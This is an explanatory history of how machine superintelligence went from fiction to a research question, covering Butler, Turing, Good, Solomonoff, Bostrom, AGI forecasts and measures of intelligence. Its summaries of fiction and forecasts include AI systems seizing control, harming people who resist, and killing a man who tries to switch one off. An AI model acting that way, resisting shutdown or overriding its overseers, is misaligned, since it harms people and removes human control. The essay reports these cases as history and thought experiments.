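# How machine superintelligence moved from science fiction to a scientific question

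## What the question is and where it began

A machine superintelligence would be an artificial intelligence (AI) system that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive domains. A chess program that beats every human does not qualify, because it can do almost nothing else. Satirists, playwrights and novelists wrote about machines overtaking people for most of a century before scientists did, and two of the first scientists to take up the idea referred to that fiction.

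People often treat three questions as one: whether machines could exceed human intelligence, when they might do so, and whether that would be dangerous. The answers are largely independent. Someone can believe that superintelligence is possible but centuries away, or that it is close and would do no harm. Many people became interested in the subject because of the danger, but the danger is not evidence about whether superintelligence is possible or when it might arrive.

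The British statistician I. J. Good answered the three questions separately as early as 1962, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling would hold machines below the level of gifted human beings. His guess for the date, offered "for what it is worth", was 1978. The date was wrong, but that is very little evidence about whether such a ceiling exists. He also worried that several such machines might come into conflict, and wanted there to be only one, under the control of the United Nations.

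### Machines in fiction

The usual starting point is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863. Samuel Butler, then aged 27 and living in the back country of Canterbury province, signed it "Cellarius". Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* was less than four years old, and Butler applied it to machinery. He wrote that machines descend from the lever much as animals descend from simpler animals, and that some kinds shrink as they develop, as the watch did from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. In his account, usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. He also argued that people keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would become for them "what intellect has been to the human race". Butler concluded that human beings were building their own successors and would end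 up living under them roughly as horses and dogs live under people. He admitted a large gap in the argument, which was that machines could not reproduce without human help, but he noted that machinery already played a part in making machinery. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

Butler expanded the letter into the machine chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a philosopher of an imaginary country makes the case. *The Book of the Machines* is better reasoned than the letter and presents a dilemma about consciousness. If the "mechanical" behaviour of plants already contains some consciousness, the higher machines may contain the germs of it too. If it contains none, then human beings descended from things without consciousness, and nothing in principle stops conscious machines from descending from the unconscious ones we have now. This is a respectable argument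 that conscious machines are possible, and it disposes of the objection that machines cannot come to think because they do not think today.

Showing that machines could become conscious gives no reason to expect that they will, so Butler's philosopher relies on the speed of their progress. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, notes that machines have made great progress in the last thousand, and asks what they might become in another twenty million. This is an extrapolation, but Butler never specified what quantity he was extrapolating. A steamship is far more complicated than a lever, for example, but the added complexity does not make it think.

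Butler did not endorse the argument himself. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the theory "obviously absurd" and explained that he had first worked it out for fun. In the novel *Erewhon*, he wanted to show readers "how easy it is to be plausible". He added in a preface to the novel that his target was the misuse of analogy in a book he declined to name, and that he had never meant to laugh at Darwin. In the letter to Darwin, he identified that book as "Butler's analogy", presumably Bishop Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* of 1736. So the first sustained case for machine successors came from a man who was demonstrating how analogies mislead. The conclusion might still be true, but Butler knew that his only evidence for it was an analogy.

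The Czech writer Karel Čapek gave the idea its most famous word, "robot", in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play he wrote in 1920. His robots are cheap and made chemically from an artificial living substance. An engineer, young Rossum, creates them by leaving out of the human design everything that does not help with work. The factory's manager tells a visitor that the result has "an enormously developed intelligence" and no soul, but the play includes almost nothing else about how a machine might become intelligent. Rossum also tries to build "Super-Robots", but they are only bigger, at twelve feet tall, and their limbs snap off. When the robots revolt, they win because they outnumber people and because governments have been using them as soldiers. They then face extinction because nobody left alive knows the formula for making more of them. Critics talked about the robots, but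 Čapek protested that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots", in a reply quoted on Seton Hill University's page on *R.U.R.*

By mid-century the machine in such stories was usually a computer or something run by one. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm obey so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. The engineers in Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954) connect the computers of ninety-six billion planets and ask whether there is a God. The machine replies that there is, and a bolt of lightning kills the man who tries to switch it off. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States and the Soviet Union race to build supercomputers, one of which improves itself until it controls the planet.

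These writers all took the intelligence for granted. It exists when the story opens, or it appears when someone solders the last wire. Brown assumed that enough connected hardware amounts to a mind, and Čapek assumed that an engineer can simplify a human being and keep the intellect. Neither argued for his assumption, and neither needed to, because both were writing about how people behave once such a machine exists. Their stories are therefore not evidence for or against the possibility of such a machine, but scientists did use the scenarios in them.

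### From fiction to technical writing

Luke Muehlhauser, who compiled a timeline of early arguments about dangerous machines, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), found that these arguments developed gradually over many decades as they passed from person to person. One of the earliest technical entries addresses Butler's admission that machines could not reproduce. The mathematician John von Neumann studied this problem in terms of automata, machines that follow definite rules. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, he argued that there is a critical level of complexity below which an automaton can only build automata simpler than itself. Above that level, it can build others as complex as itself or more so, and the process can become "explosive". His claim was about the complexity of the machines that automata can build, and a more complex machine need not be more intelligent.

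The British mathematician Alan Turing, who had set out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, brought intelligence into the discussion. Around 1951 he gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on The '51 Society, a radio discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester. He described a machine that would learn from experience under a teacher, somewhat as a child does, so that nobody would have to program every skill in advance. He then assumed for the sake of argument that such machines were possible and considered the consequences. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*.

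Turing reached the same conclusion as Butler but added a mechanism. Butler's machines improve over ages because people improve them, whereas Turing thought machines could improve by learning, and might do so quickly. Turing also appears to have been serious, while Butler had told Darwin that his version lacked "a particle of serious meaning". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark of Turing's from 1951, that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

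In the talk, however, Turing assumed that a learning machine could be built, without giving the evidence a sceptic would want. He also had no scale for measuring whether a machine could "outstrip" anybody. In a 1950 paper he had proposed judging machines by whether their typed answers could pass for a person's. That test measures resemblance to a person, so a machine much cleverer than any human would have to hide its intelligence in order to pass.

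Good had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the war and had thought about learning machines for years. His best-known contribution is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Much of the paper is about the brain, including a "subassembly" theory that modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that thought depends on groups of brain cells acting together. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". But later writers mostly remember the paper for defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good inferred that such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

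Good defined what would count as machine superintelligence, which neither Butler nor Turing had done. The machine must far surpass the cleverest people in every intellectual activity. A champion draughts program doesn't qualify, and neither do Čapek's robots, who have enormously developed intelligence but cannot work out how to make another robot. But Good gave no way to check whether a machine met the definition. He didn't list the intellectual activities or specify how far the machine had to surpass people.

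Good's evidence was also thin. In the 1962 essay he could point to programs that played draughts and proved elementary theorems. One of them had found a neat proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. If OA equals OB, triangle AOB is congruent to itself read backwards as BOA, so the angles at A and B are equal. Good thought some of these proofs were better than those the programmers would have produced, but he granted that the programs had not produced much really original thought.

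The rest of Good's argument relied on evolution. It took billions of years to produce a baby, he reasoned, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form, so the hard part should be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only slightly more again. The argument works only if the time evolution took is a fair guide to how hard the engineering will be, and Good gave no reason to think so. He accepted that he might be wrong and that people might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" at finding information.

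Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Science fiction also drew on Good. According to The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, the director Stanley Kubrick called on him while making *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), whose computer, HAL 9000, turns on its crew. The IEEE Computer Society's profile of Good records that Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the book, used the names of Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky to explain how HAL could think. In 1962 Good had also imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to join themselves into one. The two defence computers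 do the same in *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the 1970 film of Jones's novel, though the resemblance may be chance.

The word "superintelligence" eventually replaced Good's term. In *Superintelligence*, Nerlich (2024) found that the word first referred to God, in 1822, and had come to mean unusually great intellectual power by about 1876. In the English-language news archive that Nerlich searched, it first appears in a 1977 review of Algis Budrys's science fiction novel *Michaelmas*. Four years later, a newspaper announced an upcoming debate on whether to create a superintelligence.

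### The basic concepts of modern AI

Good's 1962 essay contains rough versions of some terms used today. He suggested that ordinary programming might not be enough, and that engineers might need to build networks somewhat like the brain's and train them as one trains a baby, with "positive and negative reinforcement". Current systems work roughly this way, though they resemble brains and babies only loosely.

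A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here b is another adjustable number, and f may simply replace negative sums with zero. A single unit can do very little, but a large network has many billions of weights, and its behaviour depends on their values.

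Training finds those values. The weights start random. The training program runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, and calculates for each weight whether a small increase or a small decrease would reduce that error. It adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, then repeats the process with further examples an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the shape of the network, the examples and the measure of error, but they do not write the rules that the network ends up following, and often they cannot say what those rules are. Good remarked in 1962 that the old line about a computer doing only what it is programmed to do had "begun to wear thin", and it is close to useless as a description of neural networks.

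A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word that could come next. If it gave probability p to the one that actually came next, its error is −log p. The error is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred, so confident mistakes produce large errors. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

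Part of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something and receives a score, without a correct answer to copy. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score might come from a person's judgement or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs properly.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. A language model can act as an agent if other software runs the commands it writes and returns the results to it as text. An agent fixing a bug might open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try something else.

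Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each word or fragment of text. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion fragments, would then need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Good attempted a cruder version of this calculation when he estimated the cost of his machine from the ten billion neurons of the human cortex and the speed of future electronics.

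A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems with each other or with people. Turing and Good had no benchmarks. A score is direct evidence of how well a system does the tasks in the set, but how much it shows about intelligence in general depends on whether a single number can measure intelligence.

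## How the question entered research

Good's 1965 paper had little effect on AI research for about forty years. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called Good's paper "largely unappreciated at the time" and noted that people had since discussed its ideas mostly in popular books, on internet forums and at workshops outside universities. He suspected that the subject's speculative nature put academics off. AI researchers' earlier failures to deliver what they had promised were probably a bigger reason.

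### The AI winters

Several founders of AI expected machines to match people within a generation. They were wrong, and funders cut back sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. During these slumps, known as AI winters, researchers seeking grants had good reason to promise modest results. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, but he conceded that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years already.

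Periods of commercial success also drew people away from the subject. Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, complained that industry had "lured many bright graduate students away from general theory". The attraction was expert systems, programs that apply a large stock of facts about one field, such as the diagnosis of infections. They sold well, and people could build them without a theory of general intelligence.

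Researchers also disagreed about what had gone wrong. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. His student Hans Moravec thought the computers were far too slow. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls working on simple stereoscopic vision in the early 1970s and finding that a mainframe could not do even that in real time. He then tried to work out how much computing a whole brain does.

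In 1974, Moravec first estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10¹² operations per second, a million times what AI researchers had. In the mid-1980s he tried a better method, based on the retina, which detects edges and motion. Engineers knew that a computer needed roughly 10⁹ operations per second to do the same. He scaled this up to the whole brain by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be larger than retinal ones, and got 10¹⁴. He thought at first that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach the target in ten years, but by the 1990s he expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2030. Much of that delay came from assuming a smaller budget, because he no longer expected anyone to fund a project on Apollo's scale.

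If Moravec was right, the AI winters are weak evidence about whether human-level AI is possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used Moravec's figures to argue this in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. Computers had become cheaper, but AI budgets had fallen just as fast, as researchers moved from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. For decades, they therefore had roughly the computing power of an insect and could not have succeeded, however good their ideas were. I think the argument removes one reason for pessimism but gives no reason for optimism, because researchers could have lacked the right ideas as well as the hardware.

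### Forecasts from the margins

Solomonoff had attended the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and he thought its original goal was still reachable. His 1985 paper listed six future milestones, starting with a general theory of problem solving and ending with a machine many times as capable as the entire computer science community. He estimated that the general theory would take between one and fifty years. He also wrote down a model for the last stage, which nobody discussed in the first section had done.

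Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation means that the community grows as fast as the money can buy machines. The second means that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff set A = (ln 2)/4, about 0.173, so that the human community alone would halve the price every four years. Combining the two equations gives

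dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The growth rate depends on the square of c, so each doubling of the community eventually takes about half as long as the one before, and c reaches infinity in a finite time, about eleven years if R = 0.1. Solomonoff estimated that hardware would need forty years to become cheap enough for the process to start, so c would reach infinity in about 2036 if the software is ready.

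He did not believe in the infinity, writing that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he did expect growth of at least a hundredfold. His second equation is the weak point, because he had no data showing that twice as many researchers make computing improve twice as fast. Critics could look for such data, so his argument was easier to check than Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which contained no numbers.

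Vinge's paper, written for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, gave the subject a popular name, the "singularity", meaning the point at which intelligence greater than human takes over technological progress and people can no longer foresee what happens. Vinge used no equations and based his argument mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. He reported wide disagreement about how much computing power would match the brain. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than generally believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion.

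Bostrom's 1998 paper was more careful about the numbers. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as the lower bound for a brain, and got an upper bound of about 10¹⁷ by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. He predicted that the best supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008. In a postscript of October 2005, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower bound, and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

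The hardware arrived on time but little happened, so fast hardware was clearly not enough, even if 10¹⁴ was the right figure. Bostrom had correctly predicted that machines would learn from experience, but he wrongly guessed that neuroscience would supply the software by about 2012, by revealing how the brain learns. He thought backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how to adjust each weight in a neural network, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers later used it to train networks with many billions of weights. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to outline the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that all things considered he gave it less than a 50% chance.

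### A new label and a sceptical panel

By the early 2000s a few researchers wanted to work on general intelligence again, but they had trouble finding a name for it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he was co-editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title was "Real AI", but he knew that was too controversial. When he asked friends for suggestions, Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". They learned some years later that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on the future of technology. Goertzel admits that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence means. The label didn't settle any scientific question, but researchers could use it for books and conferences without implying that their colleagues'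 work wasn't real AI.

Legg went on to write a doctoral thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence" under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI. According to TIME's 2023 profile of Legg, he would tell job applicants how soon he thought AGI might arrive, partly to see how they reacted, and he said many people found that sort of thing "completely bonkers".

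Meanwhile, in 2008, Eric Horvitz, then president of the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, among them the prominent mainstream researchers Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975.

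*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), by the panel's co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over AI. The panel wanted scientists to explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were. One reason for this skepticism was that AI scientists described their progress as "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

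The interim report records the panel's scepticism but gives almost no argument for it. It does not estimate how far away human-level AI was, or explain why machines that design machines would not speed up progress. It is therefore fairly weak evidence about superintelligence, though good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009. Some members recommended research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds, so that technical work could establish how likely each was. This was sensible, but it is hard to see how the panel could be so confident that an intelligence explosion was unlikely before anyone had defined it.

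AAAI returned to the subject in March 2025 with a report on the future of AI research. AGI was one of its 17 topics, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). AAAI (2025) names at least seven contributors who had also served in 2009, including Horvitz and Selman. In sixteen years, a group with several of the same members had gone from reassuring the public about the singularity to treating AGI as a normal part of the field.

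### Philosophers, a book and a donation

In a 2010 paper, which he developed from a talk at the Singularity Summit conference, Chalmers tried to make the subject respectable by treating it rigorously. He broke the argument for superintelligence into three premises, which run from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Anyone who rejected the conclusion would then have to say which premise they rejected and why.

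The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the paper and gathered replies to it. Uziel Awret edited the collection, and his *Introduction* (2012) matched the critics to the premises they disputed. For example, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield challenged the first premise by denying that the brain works by computation. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander challenged the last, arguing that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design intelligent machines. Someone who agrees with him can accept human-level AI and still doubt superintelligence.

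In his response, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers sorted the 26 commentaries by their writers' views. About four thought a singularity likely, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it altogether. He had wanted sceptics to say which premise they rejected, and judged that he had been "partially successful", since three of the seven firm sceptics had engaged with his arguments in detail. The editors had invited many of the writers, so the count is not a survey of philosophers or scientists. Chalmers thought a century or two should be enough to emulate a brain, but added that such "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science".

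Far more people read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). It is mostly about the dangers of superintelligence, but to explain them Bostrom had to discuss whether it was possible and how fast it might develop. Miles Brundage, in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), judged that the book had refuted the "null hypothesis" that people could go on ignoring the subject. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. Many newspaper columnists replied, correctly, that current AI was not very clever, but this did not answer Bostrom's argument, which allowed that superintelligence might be decades away.

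People who had thought about the mechanism raised better objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation is spread across the whole economy, so no single project could get far ahead of the rest. The researcher Katja Grace looked for evidence that more funding makes a technology improve faster and found surprisingly little. Her finding is also a problem for Solomonoff, whose second equation assumes a strong link between research effort and progress.

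In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers from universities and companies and people who had been writing about superintelligence. Many of them signed an open letter on research priorities. Musk then gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, $1.5 million of which went to a centre led by Bostrom. The money wasn't for finding out whether superintelligence was possible, but academics could now get grants in an area that had mostly harmed researchers' reputations.

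### Two changes of mind

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for doing much of the work that made modern neural networks possible. Neither took forecasts like Legg's seriously. In 2015 Bengio gave a reason for doubting superintelligence, quoted by Brundage, that AI research might one day run into a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity. Human intelligence might face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains. Computers as smart as people would then know much more than we do without being much smarter. But Bengio said nobody could offer "anything but informed guesses".

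In 2023 both men changed their minds. TIME reported that they now expected human-level AI in five to twenty years. "Both of them thought I was pretty crazy," Legg told the magazine. His own forecast, a 50% chance by 2028, had not changed in more than two decades.

The timing suggests that working systems convinced the two of them after arguments had failed to. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger language model GPT-4 in March 2023. By then, Chalmers's premises had been in print for thirteen years and Bostrom's book for nine, and Bengio had answered Bostrom in public without being persuaded.

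This is evidence that human-level AI is closer than most researchers had thought, because Hinton and Bengio understood the systems well and had no reason to flatter Legg. But they were reacting to public results, so counting their reaction as well as the results would count some of the evidence twice. Their new forecast was also about human-level AI, so it leaves open Bengio's old worry that progress may stall just above that level.

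In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Future of Life Institute released a stronger statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

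Chase Hardin (2026) gives the institute's account in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, where Bengio warns that AI could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". Signatures are not evidence that he is right, and the other signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the actor Stephen Fry, who had no special knowledge of the matter. The statement does show a change since 2009, when leading researchers wanted to tell the public not to worry about superintelligence. By 2025 some equally prominent researchers wanted to prohibit it.

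The following year Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at Google DeepMind that included Legg and Hutter, treated superintelligence as a research programme in *From AGI to ASI*. They write that within a decade human-level AGI had moved from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations, and they ask what could happen after that. They describe four routes to superintelligence: making AGI systems larger, finding new methods, combining many AI agents, and using AI to improve AI. They list possible bottlenecks for each route and turn the unknowns into research questions. They do not promise that any route will work, and they acknowledge that progress might soon plateau.

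Between Good's paper and DeepMind's, the study of machine superintelligence acquired definitions, theory, funding and evidence, in roughly that order. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine in 1965, and Bostrom and Goertzel's circle had clearer terms by about 2002. Solomonoff's model dates from 1985, Legg and Hutter's mathematical measure of intelligence from 2007, and Chalmers's premises from 2010. DeepMind began raising money in 2010, well before any system looked remotely general. The most persuasive evidence came last, after companies had already funded the work that produced it.

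Young people came to the question through theory and popular science. Legg made his forecast after reading a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Chalmers began thinking about an intelligence explosion as a graduate student, probably under the influence of Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Bostrom's book reached rich people in the technology industry, while established scientists mostly waited for results.

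### Whether the question is now scientific

A scientific question needs terms that someone can measure, claims that could turn out false, and rival models that make different predictions. A question can attract money and famous names without having these. Research on machine superintelligence meets all three requirements better than it did in Good's time, though it has improved more on some than on others.

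Researchers can measure what goes into an AI system much better than what comes out. Anyone with the right records can count the operations in a training run. But to show that a machine is more intelligent than a person, or far more intelligent, researchers need a scale for comparing them, and Brundage noted in 2015 that AI had no robust consensus on the nature of intelligence. Definitions of superintelligence also still differ. The Future of Life Institute defines it as a system that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Genewein and colleagues define it as one more capable than large organisations of people, so a machine could easily meet the first definition but not the second.

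Predictions with dates can be proved wrong, and some have been, such as Good's guess of 1978. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and the later date is about four years away. He also said that if he was wrong, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. That did not happen. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. This removes one reason to think Vinge was wrong, but hardware can keep improving for decades without producing a superintelligence.

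Probabilistic forecasts are harder to refute. If 2028 passes without human-level AI, Legg can fairly reply that he gave it only a 50% chance, so we would need many such forecasts to tell whether his method was any good. Chalmers's claim is even harder to refute, because he argued that superintelligence will come within centuries unless something such as a war or a deliberate decision prevents it, and nobody alive today will live long enough to see that fail. Failed attempts cannot refute the claim that superintelligence is possible, since the next attempt might succeed. We have to judge that claim by its premises, for instance that the brain does nothing a machine cannot do.

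Rival models now exist, and they do make different predictions. Genewein and colleagues start from effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. They estimate that hardware improves about 1.5 times a year, spending on it grows 2.5 times and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. What that does for intelligence depends on the returns:

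- If each equal step in capability needs ten times as much effective compute, capability rises in a straight line.
- If capability is proportional to effective compute, it rises tenfold every year.
- If AI systems also speed up the research that makes effective compute grow, the growth rate itself rises. Solomonoff's equation, with its c², is a model of this kind.
- If bottlenecks take hold, any of these curves bends over into an S-shape, as Bengio's wall would make it do.

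On a chart with a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line, Solomonoff's model curves upwards and the S-shape flattens out. But the three curves look much alike at the beginning, which is where we are. Genewein and colleagues say that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows when bottlenecks will start to slow progress. They recommend tracking how much of the research AI does and how much faster the research goes as a result. That would provide the data Solomonoff needed for his second equation in 1985. The speed and timing of a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence are therefore scientific questions, though there is a fair amount of data on the timing and very little so far on the speed. Whether superintelligence is possible at all remains partly a philosophical question.

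### The charge of fiction and ideology

Some critics think the subject only looks like science. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that the goal of AGI comes from a family of utopian ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They also argued, on engineering grounds, that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can specify what it is for. In his December 2025 essay "The Politics of Superintelligence", James O'Sullivan treated superintelligence as a story that serves the people who tell it.

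Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) gives the most detailed account of how such a story could sustain itself in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" relies on promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date. Those promises are nearly impossible to check now, so investors can stay excited for a long time. He calls the result a sociotechnical fiction, an imagined technology that people treat as more than imaginary because scientists and engineers describe it. Venture capitalists gain from this because they make money by betting on things that do not exist yet.

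This argument has some merit. A company that needs billions of dollars has a motive to say that AGI is near, and a vague definition makes that easier to say, which is a reason to trust its forecasts less. But Belsunces Gonçalves bases the argument on statements by AGI's leading promoters, and studying those statements can show why people believe a claim without showing that it is false. Likewise, Butler invented machine evolution partly as a joke, but that has no bearing on whether machines will overtake us.

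The history also fits the critique only in part. Solomonoff and Moravec reached their conclusions when the subject attracted little money and some ridicule, so venture capital cannot explain why they believed them. The central technical idea, that machines could design ever better machines, did not come mainly from novels either. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers observed that very few of the science fiction works under discussion involve it. The closest was John Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution", in which people facing an alien invasion build machines that design smarter machines until one can win the war. Some of the promises also have deadlines, including Vinge's, which is 2030.

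Hinton and Bengio also pose a problem for the critics, because both signed a statement calling for a ban on the product that the companies want to sell. A critic can reply that warnings of catastrophe also advertise how powerful the product is, and Belsunces Gonçalves counts existential fears among the uncertainties that feed the hype. This may be true of some warnings, but if promises and warnings both count as hype, it is hard to see how an AI researcher who sincerely expected superintelligence could talk about it without that counting as hype too.

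## Whether intelligence can be measured on one scale

IQ does not work as a single scale for people and machines because it only measures where someone stands among other people. Testers set the population's average score to 100 and mark each person by their distance from that average. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter pointed out that some machines might be many orders of magnitude better than others, and that the average machine would change as technology advanced. They wanted an absolute scale, on which a fly, a person and a future machine would each have a fixed place.

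### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter condensed informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into a single statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned each part of the statement into mathematics.

In this theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons. An environment is anything that returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. For example, an environment might toss two coins and pay the agent a dollar for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If they are strongly biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The agent learns what to do from rewards instead of instructions, much as a dog learns from treats.

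The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and Σ adds up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
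- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

K is called Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will print it.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not give them all equal weight. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data is the best. Most people asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity.

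The score is sensible in some easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher. A harder case is a gigantic table filled in advance with the right response to everything, which would score very well without doing anything we would call thinking. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care about what a system can do rather than how it does it.

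They did not know how well a human would score, but suggested that the score might not be very high compared with those of some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses. This makes it hard to use the score to define superintelligence, since nobody knows where humans fall on the scale.

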